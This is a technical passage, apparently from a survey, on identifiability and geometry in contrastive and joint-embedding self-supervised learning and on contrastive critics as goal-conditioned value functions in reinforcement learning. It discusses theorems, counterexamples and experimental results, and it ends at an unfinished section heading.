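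| Latent variables | Batch size | Raw observations | SIGReg | VICReg | InfoNCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 256 | 0.781 | 0.999998 | 0.999996 | 0.951 |
| 16 | 256 | 0.734 | 0.99999 | 0.99999 | 0.9999 |
| 128 | 256 | 0.739 | 0.9999 | 0.9999 | 0.567 |
| 2,048 | 256 | 0.768 | 0.9990 | 0.9991 | 0.727 |
| 4,096 | 256 | 0.768 | 0.663 | 0.652 | 0.727 |
| 4,096 | 1,024 | 0.768 | 0.9994 | not reported | not reported |

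SIGReg and VICReg recovered the latent variables almost perfectly up to 2,048 dimensions. InfoNCE did worse than the raw observations at 64 dimensions and above. The paper attributes this to the fixed scale of InfoNCE's critic, which was the negative squared distance. If 32 latent variables are recovered correctly, the average squared distance is 3.2 between partners and 64 between independent observations. The partner is then so easy to identify that the loss is almost zero, and many other encoders could achieve a similarly low loss. Adjusting the scale to the dimension would presumably help, so this is weak evidence against InfoNCE in general.

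At 4,096 dimensions and a batch size of 256, all three methods did worse than the raw observations. Increasing the batch to 1,024 restored SIGReg's score to 0.9994. Klindt and colleagues attribute the failure to the batch size, since 256 vectors cannot determine a covariance matrix in 4,096 dimensions. This can't be the full explanation, because 256 vectors are also too few for 2,048 dimensions, where training succeeded, and 1,024 are too few for 4,096, where SIGReg succeeded. Klindt and colleagues did not determine how large the batch needs to be.

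Training needs both parts of the loss. On two-dimensional data like the spiral, an ordinary network recovered the latent variables with an $R^2$ of 0.99 when the Gaussian penalty had a small weight. In a search over settings, $R^2$ fell to about zero when the penalty made up half of the loss, whatever the correlation between partners. The encoder then produced Gaussian outputs that were almost unrelated to the latent variables.

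### Are real latent variables Gaussian and independent?

All these experiments used latent variables that the researchers chose. Klindt and colleagues say that observations alone cannot show whether real-world latent variables are Gaussian, and that classical ICA's assumption of non-Gaussian sources cannot be tested this way either. They defend the Gaussian because it requires the fewest assumptions beyond a fixed mean and covariance. They also argue that the variables relevant to a task are often sums of many small influences, which tend towards a Gaussian by the central limit theorem.

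They acknowledge that these are arguments rather than evidence, and simple scenes offer counterexamples. The position of a ball on a table is not obviously a sum of many small influences, and the table's edges limit it. Hue is circular, so no Gaussian variable can represent it without a discontinuity. Theorem 3 assumes Gaussian latent variables and its proof relies on them, although the paper replies that the theorem does not need them. The theorem relaxes only the requirements on the encoder.

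The independence assumption matters less if the latent variables are jointly Gaussian and change at the same rate. Correlated variables are then a linear mixture of independent ones, so the encoder still recovers them up to a linear transformation, though that transformation is no longer just a rotation. Klindt and colleagues leave the harder case of nonlinear dependence open. In their test on a simulated robot arm, the encoder recovered the joint angles much less well when the data came from a trained policy.

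They also tested photographs, whose true latent variables are unknown. They trained linear probes to predict human-labelled features of ImageNet pictures, such as pose, colour and background. Over the nine features with enough examples, average accuracy was 67.7% for LeJEPA, compared with 62.8% for iBOT and 58.9% for DINO, two other methods trained on the same images. Guessing would give 50%. The ranking fits the theory, but predicting yes-or-no labels with this accuracy is far from recovering latent variables. The comparison may also favour LeJEPA, because it used LeJEPA's own 64 outputs but reduced the other networks' 768 dimensions to 64.

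### From a rotation to individual variables

Even when the theorem applies, each output may mix several latent variables. Rotating an isotropic Gaussian vector does not change its distribution, so no penalty on the distribution of the embeddings can identify the original axes. This mixing does not affect a planner that uses only distances, but it does affect a controller that should change one variable and leave the others alone.

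*DSReg* recovers the latent variables from how the observations depend on them. Each latent variable affects some set of observed variables, which the paper calls its dependency footprint. Suppose $z_1$ affects the first two of three sensors and $z_2$ affects the last two, which makes four dependencies. If we rotate the latent variables by 45 degrees, each new variable generally affects all three sensors, which makes six. DSReg therefore searches for the rotation of the embedding that gives the fewest dependencies.

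The paper proves that this recovers every latent variable up to order and sign if no two footprints are identical, a condition it calls Structural Diversity. Footprints may overlap or even contain one another. The proof also assumes away coincidences in which two variables' effects on a sensor always cancel. Users can apply the method to a trained encoder.

Structural Diversity is plausible for sensors that each measure a different part of a system, but it can fail for pixels. If a ball can be anywhere in the picture, its horizontal and vertical positions affect the same pixels. Their footprints are then identical, so the theorem does not guarantee that DSReg separates them.

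Some applications only need to separate groups of variables. *SplitJEPA* (Hua, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides the latent variables into a block $z_H$ that should stay the same across certain pairs, such as the position of an object, and a block $z_L$ that may change, such as the lighting. The method uses two kinds of pairs. The first kind follows the Gaussian model above, which lets the method recover the latent variables up to a rotation. In the second kind, both members share $z_H$ but differ in $z_L$, as when two cameras photograph the same scene.

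Let $r_H$ be the part of the embedding meant to represent $z_H$. After the first step, $r_H=A_{11}z_H+A_{12}z_L$, so for two observations that share $z_H$, the values of $r_H$ differ by $A_{12}$ times the change in $z_L$. Training $r_H$ to be the same for both makes this difference zero. If the changes in $z_L$ cover every direction across the data, $A_{12}$ must be zero. Because the whole map is a rotation, the rest of the embedding then cannot depend on $z_H$, and each block is recovered up to its own rotation.

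The condition on $z_L$ fails if some changes always occur together. If the lights dim by a fixed amount whenever the camera moves, some combination of lighting and camera position stays constant in every pair, and the method cannot distinguish it from a property of the scene. Hua and colleagues also show that when agreement is only approximate, the size of $A_{12}$ is at most $\sqrt{\epsilon/\mu}$, where the mean squared disagreement in $r_H$ is at most $\epsilon$ and the changes in $z_L$ have a mean square of at least $\mu$ in every direction. With $\epsilon=0.01$ and $\mu=0.25$, for example, the limit is 0.2. This bound assumes that the first step recovered the latent variables exactly up to a rotation, so SplitJEPA depends on the Gaussian premises as much as LeJEPA does.

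## When the loss does not determine the geometry

The identifiability theorems guarantee that every optimal encoder has the same geometry up to a rotation, but only if the pairs are generated in a suitable way. With other pairs, a useful encoder and a useless one can have equally low loss, or a distorted encoder can have a lower loss than a faithful one. The architecture and the training procedure then determine which encoder is learned.

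### A useless encoder with the same loss

In *Understanding Contrastive Learning Requires Incorporating Inductive Biases*, Saunshi, Ash and colleagues (2022) study disjoint views, where no two photographs can produce the same view. The views of each photograph then form a separate piece of the positive-pair graph.

Suppose we shuffle any good encoder's embeddings among the photographs, so that each view of one photograph gets the embedding that the old encoder gave to the same distortion of another. Views of the same photograph stay as close together as before, and the embeddings as a whole occupy the same points, so the loss does not change if all photographs are equally common. But a photograph's position is no longer related to its class. Like the earlier counterexample with randomly placed photographs, this works only for disjoint views.

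A counting argument limits how well a linear classifier can do on the shuffled encoder's output. In $d$ dimensions, a linear classifier can divide $N$ points into two groups in at most about $(eN/d)^d$ ways, far fewer than the $2^N$ possible labellings. With a million photographs, 128 dimensions and two equally common classes, even the best linear classifier labels less than 53% of the photographs correctly after almost any shuffle.

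Saunshi and colleagues prove more generally that for any encoder, there is another whose loss is no higher and whose classification error is at least $1/2-O(\sqrt{d\log N/N})$. Any guarantee that depends only on the loss, the pairs and the number of dimensions, such as the linear-probe bound for the positive-pair graph, must also hold for this second encoder. With disjoint views, it therefore cannot ensure accuracy much better than guessing.

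### A linear encoder that beats a network

Their main example uses lists of $D$ numbers, each $+1$ or $-1$, with a label that depends only on the first $k$. A view keeps the first $k$ numbers and multiplies the rest by a random factor $s$ between 0 and 1. The scaling weakens only the numbers that are irrelevant to the label, but it preserves their signs. Each view therefore still determines the whole original list, so views of different lists are disjoint.

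| Encoder | Contrastive loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Best case at the minimum (constructed) | 4.939 | 100% |
| Worst case at the minimum (constructed) | 4.939 | 50% |
| Two-layer network | 5.039 | 74.1% |
| Two-layer network with weight decay | 5.040 | 89.5% |
| Linear encoder | 5.134 | 99.5% |

The linear encoder has the highest loss in the table and almost perfect accuracy. Correlations between partners explain this. A relevant coordinate is identical in both partners, so its correlation is 1. For an irrelevant coordinate, the two partners have independent factors $s$ and $s'$, and the correlation is

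$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[s]\,\mathbb{E}[s']}{\mathbb{E}[s^2]}=\frac{1/4}{1/3}=0.75.$$

A linear encoder with $k$ outputs therefore does best by keeping the relevant coordinates. A network that can compute signs has many more options, because the sign of an irrelevant coordinate is also identical in both partners, as is any product of signs. These features all have correlation 1, so the loss does not favor the relevant ones.

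Saunshi and colleagues prove a guarantee that does hold here, for linear encoders and the spectral contrastive loss. If the label is one of the relevant coordinates, the classification error is at most $32k$ times the amount by which the encoder's loss exceeds the best linear encoder's loss.

### Do the views of real photographs overlap?

To test whether real views are disjoint, Saunshi and colleagues trained a network for each CIFAR-10 class to identify which of the class's 5,000 training images a view came from. The networks averaged more than 99.5% accuracy on new views, so even images of the same class almost never shared a view.

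This test compares only 5,000 images, so it doesn't show that the positive-pair graph over all possible images is disconnected. It does make strong overlap a less safe assumption, and the earlier bound is weak when overlap is small. If the best classifier misidentifies which image a view came from with probability $\epsilon$, the eigenvalue gap $1-\gamma_{k+1}$ is at most about $2\epsilon$, and one term of the bound divides the excess loss by the square of a gap no larger than this. With $\epsilon=0.005$, training would have to come within roughly 0.0001 of the minimum loss before the bound became informative.

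In another experiment, they made the views disjoint by adding a few pseudorandom pixels to the images. A ResNet-18, a convolutional network, was unaffected and still classified well, though its contrastive loss was far from the minimum. A vision transformer and an MLP-Mixer, two architectures with fewer built-in assumptions about images, reached a much lower loss but classified little better than chance. The researchers measured both loss and accuracy on unseen images, so ordinary overfitting does not explain the difference.

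The three architectures behaved alike with the standard distortions and no added pixels. But Saunshi and colleagues adversarially changed the training procedure and slightly modified the ResNet, and found an encoder with low loss and poor accuracy for these distortions too.

Experiments on text gave similar results. An encoder that averages word vectors classified news articles into four topics with about 90% accuracy under every kind of distortion tested. When each view was the first or second half of an article, a recurrent network and a transformer reached low losses but classified the topics poorly. Adding the full article as a third possible view fixed this for both networks. Overlap between views of different articles cannot explain the improvement, because such views are even less likely to coincide when some are complete articles.

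### Including the architecture in the guarantee

HaoChen and Ma (2022), in *A Theoretical Study of Inductive Biases in Contrastive Learning*, respond by counting only the clusters that a network can separate. For a group $S$ of views and a function $g$, they define

$$Q_S(g)=\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(g(x)-g(x^+))^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[(g(x)-g(x'))^2\big]},$$

where $x$ and $x^+$ are partners, $x'$ is independent of $x$, and all of them lie in $S$. If $S$ consists of two unconnected parts and $g$ takes a different constant value on each, then $Q_S(g)=0$.

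A division into $m$ clusters is minimal implementable if the network can output which cluster a view belongs to, and if $Q_S(g)$ is at least some $\beta>0$ for every cluster $S$ and every linear function $g$ of the embeddings the network can produce. A cluster may still contain thousands of unconnected pieces, provided the network cannot tell them apart.

Their theorem uses a loss that pulls partners together and pushes the covariance matrix of the embeddings towards the identity. If the label is constant on each cluster, the best encoder the network can represent with $m$ outputs allows a linear probe with mean squared error of at most

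$$\frac{\alpha}{\beta}\cdot\frac{P_{\max}}{P_{\min}-\alpha},$$

where $\alpha$ is the probability that partners fall in different clusters, and $P_{\max}$ and $P_{\min}$ are the probabilities of the largest and smallest clusters.

In the example with lists of signs, suppose only the first coordinate is relevant. The graph has $2^D$ separate pieces, so a theory that ignores the architecture needs an enormous number of dimensions. Linear functions with a constant term can implement only two clusters, $x_1=1$ and $x_1=-1$. Inside either cluster, the mean squared change of any linear function between partners is a quarter of its change between independent views, so $\beta=1/4$. No pair spans the two clusters, so $\alpha=0$ and the error bound is zero with two dimensions.

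HaoChen and Ma also report that a ResNet-18 can implement only a small number of clusters on CIFAR-10. But for a deep network, the theorem does not predict which clusters these are, so anyone using the guarantee has to check separately that the clusters match the classes of interest.

### Latent variables that never change within a pair

The shuffled encoders put photographs in the wrong places, but their loss is no lower than a good encoder's. With restricted pairs, a distorted encoder can even have a strictly lower loss than a faithful one. Zaliaduonis and colleagues trace this to violations of what they call the diversity condition. The condition holds if, for almost every anchor, any region of the latent space where the partner can never fall has probability zero overall. The von Mises–Fisher pairs in the theorem for the sphere satisfy it.

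Suppose instead that the latent variables are a position on a globe, and that partners always have the same latitude but different longitudes. Latitude could stand for the colour of a ball, which stays the same as the ball moves. An anchor in the northern hemisphere never has a partner in the southern hemisphere, even though half of all observations come from there, so the condition fails. (It would also fail if every variable changed but only by a limited amount, as when a ball moves at most five centimetres between frames. The theorem below covers only variables that stay exactly fixed.)

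Write the latent vector as $z=(u,v)$, where $u$ is the fixed part and $v$ the varying part, and consider an encoder that shrinks $v$ by a factor $\lambda<1$ and rescales the result to length 1. Two partners have the same $u$, and therefore also the same $\|v\|$, so the cosine between their embeddings is

$$\frac{\|u\|^2+\lambda^2\,v^\top\tilde v}{\|u\|^2+\lambda^2\|v\|^2}.$$

The cosine between partners rises as $\lambda$ falls, because the encoder moves points towards the poles of the globe, where the circles of latitude are smaller and partners are closer together. For example, if $u=0.6$ and the partners are 60 degrees of longitude apart, the cosine is 0.68 without shrinking and 0.70 at $\lambda=0.9$.

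Moving points towards the poles makes the embeddings less uniform, which raises the other part of the loss. The uniform distribution minimises that part, so a small departure from uniformity raises it only by an amount proportional to $(1-\lambda)^2$, while the gain in alignment is proportional to $1-\lambda$. For $\lambda$ close enough to 1, the gain is larger. All rotations have the same loss, so this encoder has a lower loss than any rotation, even with unlimited data and negatives.

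### Correcting the negatives

The mismatch arises because partners share a latitude but negatives come from the whole globe. Zaliaduonis and colleagues therefore analyse a corrected loss whose negatives have the same $u$ as the anchor. With a suitable temperature, every rotation then minimises the loss.

But other encoders minimise the corrected loss too. For example, an encoder could turn each circle of latitude by a different angle, which changes straight meridians into spirals. The loss only compares points on the same circle, and the distances between those points stay the same, so the twist does not change its value. The corrected loss is also hard to use in practice, because it requires negatives that match the anchor in the fixed variables, which nobody observes. The paper suggests approximating these negatives with further distortions of the anchor.

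The experiments testing the theory used points drawn from a sphere in three dimensions and transformed in five ways, with the first latent coordinate held fixed within each pair. They compared a general-purpose network with "inverse" encoders, whose structure mirrors the transformation they must undo. The table gives $R^2$ for recovering the latent variables linearly.

| Transformation | All variables change, general network | One fixed, general network | One fixed, corrected loss | One fixed, inverse encoder |
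|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.63 | 0.99 |
| Linear | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| Random invertible network | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.60 | not available |
| Piecewise rotations | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| Spiral | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 1.00 |

Failed training does not explain the general network's poor representation. With no transformation and one variable fixed, the network reached a lower contrastive loss (5.71) than the inverse encoder (6.06), which recovered the latent variables almost perfectly.

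The correction helped in four of the five cases but fell well short of the inverse encoders. It also made an inverse encoder worse in the case with no transformation, where $R^2$ dropped to 0.71 when all the negatives shared the anchor's fixed coordinate. The inverse encoders' success is limited evidence that changing the architecture solves the problem, because their designers knew the form of the transformation, which nobody knows for photographs.

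On CIFAR-10, the paper compared a ResNet-18, a vision transformer and a plain fully connected network, each with about 11 million parameters, over five runs per setting. The ResNet had the highest probe accuracy and the fully connected network the lowest under every set of distortions. The gap between them was moderate with all distortions applied and much larger without cropping. This fits the idea that architecture matters more when pairs vary less. But class accuracy does not measure whether an encoder recovers latent variables, as the paper acknowledges, and cropping may help for reasons other than diversity.

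### Content and style

Other theorists see fixed variables as an advantage. According to Zaliaduonis and colleagues, *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (Julius von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) divides the latent variables into content, which the distortions leave unchanged, and style, which they may change. It proves that contrastive learning identifies the content as a block, even when content and style depend on each other.

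*The Trade-off between Universality and Label Efficiency of Representations from Contrastive Learning* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proves a related result for a simpler model, in which the partner's style is drawn afresh and all embeddings have the same length. The best encoder then ignores style completely. It responds to a content variable if the embeddings are long enough. The required length is smaller for a variable that often differs between observations whose other content is the same. If a ball's hue is fixed within pairs and its position is random, the best encoder represents hue and discards position.

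In both accounts, the loss favours the fixed variables at the expense of the others. The accounts differ on whether this is a success, which depends on whether later tasks need the discarded variables. Like the critics of architecture-free guarantees, Shi and colleagues conclude that bounding later prediction error requires further assumptions about the data and the encoder.

The accounts also use different standards of recovery. Identifying content as a block requires recovering it only up to an invertible function, whereas Zaliaduonis and colleagues require recovering all the latent variables up to a rotation. The difference matters in their experiment with ten latent variables. With a linear transformation, $R^2$ was 0.97 when every variable changed within pairs, 0.02 when one was fixed, 0.10 when five were fixed and 0.30 when nine were. An encoder that linearly recovered only the fixed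 variables would have scored 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 in the last three cases.

So a linear model could recover little even of the content. One plausible reason is that the uniformity term favours embeddings that cover the whole sphere, and an encoder can cover it with fewer variables only by transforming them nonlinearly. The content theorem allows this, but a linear probe for the content may then fail.

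### Distances that no embedding can have

In weighted contrastive learning, the designer chooses a similarity $w_{ij}=e^{-d_{ij}}$ for each pair of samples. With a squared-distance critic, the encoder must map the samples to points whose squared distances match the $d_{ij}$ up to a constant. Vock and colleagues treat this as a distance geometry problem.

Some lists of distances do not match any arrangement of points. Suppose three towns are each 1 kilometre from a road junction and 2 kilometres from each other by road. If the $d_{ij}$ are the squares of these distances, no arrangement works, because each pair of towns would have to lie on opposite sides of the junction, which is impossible for three towns.

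Adding a constant to all the squared distances could make the third town fit. But if each town contains many samples that should coincide, the constant would also make those samples equally far apart. Placing $n$ points at equal distances takes $n-1$ dimensions, so with enough samples the constant has to be zero. The encoder then has to distort some of the distances, and we can't tell which from the list alone.

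The loss determines the geometry when an exact solution exists under Vock and colleagues' conditions. But with ordinary pairs and disjoint views, the similarity between any two different photographs is zero. The loss then gives no reason to place a bulldog closer to another bulldog than to a cruise ship, so shuffling does not make the loss worse.

Vock and colleagues tested their predictions on MNIST digits. When all ten classes were equally similar to each other, the ideal embedding was ten equidistant points, which need nine dimensions. The learned embedding matched this ideal better as dimensions were added, up to nine, where the ideal arrangement explained about 90% of the variance after the best rotation and shift. They then combined class with the thickness and slant of each digit, which needs 11 dimensions. With only two dimensions, the ideal arrangement still explained 93% of the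 variance within each class, but 46% overall. The researchers specified the similarities in these tests from labels. In self-supervised learning the target similarities are implicit, and Vock and colleagues leave characterising them to future work.

### From minima to training dynamics

Results about minima leave out how training reaches them. In the example with lists of signs, weight decay, which shrinks a network's weights during training, raised accuracy from 74% to 90% with almost no change in the loss.

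*Dynamics Over Landscape* (Calder and Lee, 2026) argues that training dynamics explain the success of contrastive learning better than the loss does. It proves that an encoder is a strict local minimum of the loss, up to rotation, if it sends all views of a photograph to one point and every photograph to one of a few symmetric points on the sphere. This holds regardless of which photographs share a point.

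However, the proof covers only changes that move all the photographs at one point together. Suppose half the photographs are at one point, the other half are at the opposite point, and $\tau=0.5$. Splitting one group into two halves 20 degrees apart lowers Calder and Lee's version of the loss from 0.412 to 0.402, so this encoder is not a local minimum if photographs at the same point can move separately. The shuffling argument is a safer basis for their conclusion, because it produces many encoders with the same minimal loss.

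The neural kernel is a table of how a training step for one observation affects the embeddings of others, and it changes as the network trains. In their main result, Calder and Lee prove that, under a specific assumption about how the distortions connect observations, clusters become linearly separable in finite time once the influence within clusters exceeds the influence between them by a sufficient margin. In experiments on synthetic shapes, images, text and data from partial differential equations, this margin rose sharply before the clusters separated.

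They do not prove that training produces the margin, and they leave open why it appears. The condition is also close to what it is meant to explain, because a network whose updates already treat members of the same cluster alike has largely found that cluster.

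## Goal-conditioned value functions as contrastive critics

When positive pairs match a state and action with a later state from the same trajectory, the optimal critic encodes a goal-conditioned value function. This follows from the density-ratio result once we write value as a probability.

### Value as the probability of a goal

Suppose an agent in state $s$ takes action $a$ and then follows its policy $\pi$. Draw a random number of steps $t$, where each $t=0,1,2,\dots$ has probability $(1-\gamma)\gamma^t$, and look at the state the agent is in after $t$ steps. The distribution of that state is the discounted occupancy measure,

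$$p^\pi(g\mid s,a)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,P^\pi(s_t=g\mid s_0=s,a_0=a).$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ sets how far ahead it looks. With $\gamma=0.99$, the average delay is 99 steps.

If the agent receives a reward of $1-\gamma$ for every step it spends at a goal $g$, and zero otherwise, its expected reward at step $t$ is $(1-\gamma)P^\pi(s_t=g\mid s,a)$. The discounted sum of these expected rewards is the formula above, so the value $Q_g^\pi(s,a)$ is the probability of the goal under the occupancy measure, or its probability density if states are continuous.

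Eysenbach and colleagues give the reward one step earlier, based on the probability of being at the goal at the next step. The discounted sum of rewards from the current step therefore leaves out the current state and divides the remaining terms by $\gamma$. Neither change depends on the action, so both versions rank actions the same way.

Suppose an agent moves from A to B, then to C, and stays there forever. With $\gamma=0.5$, the delay is zero steps with probability 0.5, one step with probability 0.25, and two or more with probability 0.25. Each row of the table gives the occupancy measure for one starting state.

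| Start | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| B | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Goals B and C have the same value from A even though B is closer, because the agent passes through B but stays in C. Value depends on how soon the agent arrives and how long it stays.

### The critic-value identity

Eysenbach and colleagues learn these values by training a critic $f(s,a,g)$ to distinguish real pairs of $(s,a)$ and $g$ from random ones, as word2vec does for words. The positive example for $(s,a)$ is a state from later in the same trajectory, after a random delay drawn from the distribution above. The negative example comes from $p(g)$, the distribution of such future states over all the data.

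Let $\nu(s,a)$ be the probability of drawing a state and action. The triple $(s,a,g)$ then appears as a positive with weight $q^+=\nu(s,a)\,p^\pi(g\mid s,a)$ and as a negative with weight $q^-=\nu(s,a)\,p(g)$. As with word2vec, the best critic satisfies $e^{f^*}=q^+/q^-$, which *Counterfactual Rollouts for Offline Contrastive Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves for this setting. The factor $\nu(s,a)$ cancels, so

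$$f^*(s,a,g)=\log Q_g^\pi(s,a)-\log p(g).$$

The last term depends only on the goal, so for a given state and goal, the action with the highest score also has the highest value. The agent can choose this action without knowing $p(g)$.

Scores for different goals are not comparable in this way. If the three states of the chain are equally common as starting points, $p(g)$ is 1/4 for B and 7/12 for C. From A, the critic's score is $\log(0.25/0.25)=0$ for B and $\log(0.25\times12/7)=-0.85$ for C, although both goals have a value of 0.25. C scores lower because it is a more common future state than B, averaged over all starting points.

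### Why InfoNCE needs a correction

InfoNCE determines the optimal critic only up to an additive function of the anchor. Here the anchor includes the action, so this function, $c(s,a)$, can change how the critic ranks actions.

Suppose the agent in A can also take a shortcut that leads straight to C with probability 0.4 and to a dead end otherwise. The shortcut's value for reaching C is $0.5\times0.4=0.2$, compared with 0.25 for stepping to B, so the step to B should score $\log(0.25/0.2)=0.22$ higher. A critic that adds 1 to all of the shortcut's scores has the same InfoNCE loss but ranks the shortcut above the step to B.

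We can remove the free term $c(s,a)$ because the density ratio, averaged over random goals, is 1 for every state and action. The average of $e^{f^*}$ over random goals is therefore $e^{c(s,a)}$. Eysenbach and colleagues add a penalty that pushes this average towards the same value for every state-action pair. *Arrive and Survive* (2026) instead subtracts the logarithm of the average from the scores afterwards. The symmetrised loss also removes $c(s,a)$, leaving only one free constant at its optimum.

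Failures that end a trajectory cause another problem, which also affects the binary loss. Suppose the dead end is a crash, after which the data contain no more states. After the shortcut, the recorded states have a total weight of 0.7, with 0.5 on A and 0.2 on C. Positives come only from recorded states, so C makes up $0.2/0.7=0.29$ of them, and the shortcut now looks better than stepping to B. *Arrive and Survive* restores the true value by adding the logarithm of the surviving weight, here 0.7, to the score.

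### The value belongs to the policy that collected the data

The identity gives the value of an action if the agent afterwards behaves as it did in the data. Suppose at B the agent continued to C half the time and otherwise went to the dead end. Stepping to B then has a value of 0.125, below the shortcut's 0.2, so the critic scores the shortcut higher. Stepping to B would be better for an agent that always continued to C.

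When an agent is trained on many goals, its data include trajectories collected while pursuing different goals. The critic estimates how often this mixture of behaviours reaches $g$, but the policy conditioned on $g$ may reach it much more often. *Imagining Goals with Geometric Horizon Models for Policy Generalization* (2026) therefore describes the learned value as on-policy.

Collecting new data can correct the ranking. In the example, an agent that follows the critic learns to always continue from B. If it still occasionally steps to B, that step has a value of 0.25 in the new data, and the next critic ranks B first.

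Eysenbach and colleagues prove a guarantee for one such round, assuming a finite number of states and actions and an optimal critic. They discard a trajectory if its probability under the policy for the intended goal differs by more than a fraction $\epsilon$ from its probability under the policy for the goal it reached. The new policy's expected return is then lower than the old one's by at most $2\gamma\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$, which is $198\epsilon$ at $\gamma=0.99$. The return is at most 1 when the number of states is finite, so at this $\gamma$ the bound is informative only if $\epsilon$ is below about 0.005. The main experiments did not use this filter, which sometimes hurt performance.

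### Direction and finite dimension

The pairs are also directed in time. In the chain, goal B has a value of 0.25 from state A, but goal A has a value of 0 from state B. A single shared encoder would give both directions the same inner product, so the method needs separate encoders $\phi(s,a)$ and $\psi(g)$.

The proof allows the critic to be any function, but in practice the critic computes a score from two vectors, which had 64 dimensions in most of the 2022 experiments. As with images, these scores may only approximate the density ratio, and they cannot represent the value of 0 for going from B back to A. The identity does not bound the resulting error.

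Small errors in the critic can change which action an agent chooses. If an agent reaches a goal after $T$ steps and stays there, the value is $\gamma^T$. At $\gamma=0.99$, an action that delays arrival by one step lowers the score by only 0.01. An error of that size hardly affects how well the critic distinguishes real future states from random ones, but it can reverse the ranking of two actions.

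### The experiments of 2022 and 2024

In 2022, Eysenbach and colleagues tested contrastive learning on simulated robots without giving them rewards. They compared it with imitating trajectories that had reached a goal, learning a model of future states, and an actor-critic method that relabelled past attempts with the goals they had reached. When the agents observed positions directly, only contrastive learning solved the hardest task, moving a block from one bin to another. The model of future states did best in a maze whose goals were two coordinates. When the agents observed images instead, contrastive learning succeeded less than half of the time at pushing an object and at the bin task on one robot arm, but the other methods made no progress on either.

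They also trained on fixed data from a simulated four-legged robot in mazes. Contrastive learning beat the earlier methods on five of six data sets. In the two large mazes, it succeeded 49% and 54% of the time. IQL, which uses temporal-difference learning (learning the value of a state from its estimate for the next one), succeeded 40% and 48% of the time. This comparison favours contrastive learning somewhat, since IQL did not relabel trajectories with the goals they had reached.

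One experiment tested the geometry directly by using linear regression on $\phi(s,a)$ to predict the length of the shortest path to the goal in a nine-room maze, which the agent observed as images. The predictions were better with contrastive features than with features from the actor-critic method or a random network. Since the shortest path goes around walls, the contrastive features had captured more than straight-line distance. They were robust to some changes in the image but not others. In a pushing task, changing the object's colour lowered the success rate only from 78% to 73%, but changing the table from white to yellow lowered it to zero.

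*Accelerating Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning Algorithms and Research* (Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues, 2024) sped up these experiments, so that 10 million steps took about 10 minutes on one GPU. Several variants of InfoNCE outperformed the binary loss, for which the identity holds without correction. All the experiments used the penalty on the free term, which the paper described as essential. Larger networks generally helped, but at the greatest width tested, adding layers stopped helping unless the activations were normalised.

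### Deeper networks

In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) trained much deeper networks on ten simulated tasks. They used InfoNCE with a score that rises as the embeddings of the state-action pair and the goal get closer. Shortcut connections between blocks of layers, normalised activations and a smooth activation function kept training stable. For six of the tasks, the table gives the average number of steps, out of 1,000, that the agent spent near the goal.

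| Task | 4 layers | 64 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Robot arm, easy pushing | 308 | 762 |
| Four-legged robot, big maze | 61 | 441 |
| Four-legged robot, U4 maze | 11 | 286 |
| Humanoid, open ground | 13 | 649 |
| Humanoid, U-shaped maze | 3.2 | 159 |
| Humanoid, big maze | 0.06 | 59 |

The improvement in the last row is roughly a thousandfold, mainly because the shallow network almost never reached the goal. Performance often jumped at a particular depth, such as 8 layers in the four-legged robot's big maze. In the humanoid's U-shaped maze, performance kept improving up to 1,024 layers in the critic, though training at that depth took 134 hours instead of 3. Standard temporal-difference methods gained nothing from more than four layers.

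In the U4 maze, the robot must first move away from the goal to get around a wall. The 4-layer critic gave high values to positions close to the goal in a straight line, even with the wall in between. The 64-layer critic's values followed the path through the maze. This visualisation covers one maze, but it fits the identity, because the correct value depends on the route the agent can take.

It also differs from the case of the lists of signs, where a more flexible network reached a lower loss but learned a worse representation. Here, the loss defines the value the agent needs, so a network that reaches a lower loss can estimate that value better.

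Better data explains part of the improvement from depth. Wang and colleagues had one network collect data and trained both a deep and a shallow network on it. When the collector was deep, the deep learner did much better than the shallow one, so flexibility also mattered. When the collector was shallow, both learners did poorly. On fixed data sets, Wang and colleagues found little benefit from depth, and in two of three environments performance fell sharply as depth increased from 4 to 64 layers.

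The number of layers may matter less than how well training uses them. In *ANCRe* (2026), a 16-layer network that learned which layers to connect by shortcuts matched or beat an ordinary 64-layer network.

### Sequences of actions

In *Three Steps at a Time*, Korniak, Dybek and colleagues (2026) gave the critic a sequence of actions instead of one. The policy also produced sequences, while the positives were still random future states from the same trajectory. Using three actions raised the success rate by an average of 93% over 11 tasks in which the agent collected its own data, and by 32% over 18 robot manipulation data sets.

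The gains on fixed data came mostly from noisy data sets. On puzzles, average success rose from 9% to 34% with noisy data but stayed about the same with cleaner data (29% and 28%). A temporal-difference method still did better on the noisy puzzles, at 40%, although that number comes from an earlier study with different settings.

Korniak and colleagues suggest that a sequence of actions gives the critic more information about the goal than a single action does. They measured how often the critic could pick an anchor's true future state out of a batch. Adding one action to the critic's input raised this accuracy by about 4.5 percentage points over the state alone, and adding 30 actions raised it by about 9.5. Most of the contrastive task therefore depends on the state, leaving only a small part that matters for choosing an action.

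A more accurate critic did not always give a better policy. In the same experiment, success peaked at about 72% with five actions and was near zero with 30, even though the 30-action critic was more accurate. Training a five-action critic to imitate the 30-action one produced a policy that succeeded about half of the time. The 30-action critic therefore contained useful information, but the 30-action policy had failed to learn good sequences from it.

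To isolate the effect on representations, they trained a critic for single actions to imitate a critic for action sequences. The resulting policy did 30% to 100% better than standard contrastive learning on three data sets. They attribute the gain to better representations, but the imitation used expectile regression, which can give more weight to high values than to low ones. If it did so here, some of the gain could come from the new critic favouring actions that begin good sequences, instead of averaging over what the data-collecting policy did next.

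The identity also needs more care with action sequences when outcomes are random. Later actions in the data respond to intermediate states, so a corrective movement can reveal that a robot has slipped. The critic then measures what an action sequence indicates about the future, which may differ from what the sequence would cause if the agent carried it out without observing the intermediate states.

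### Goals given in language

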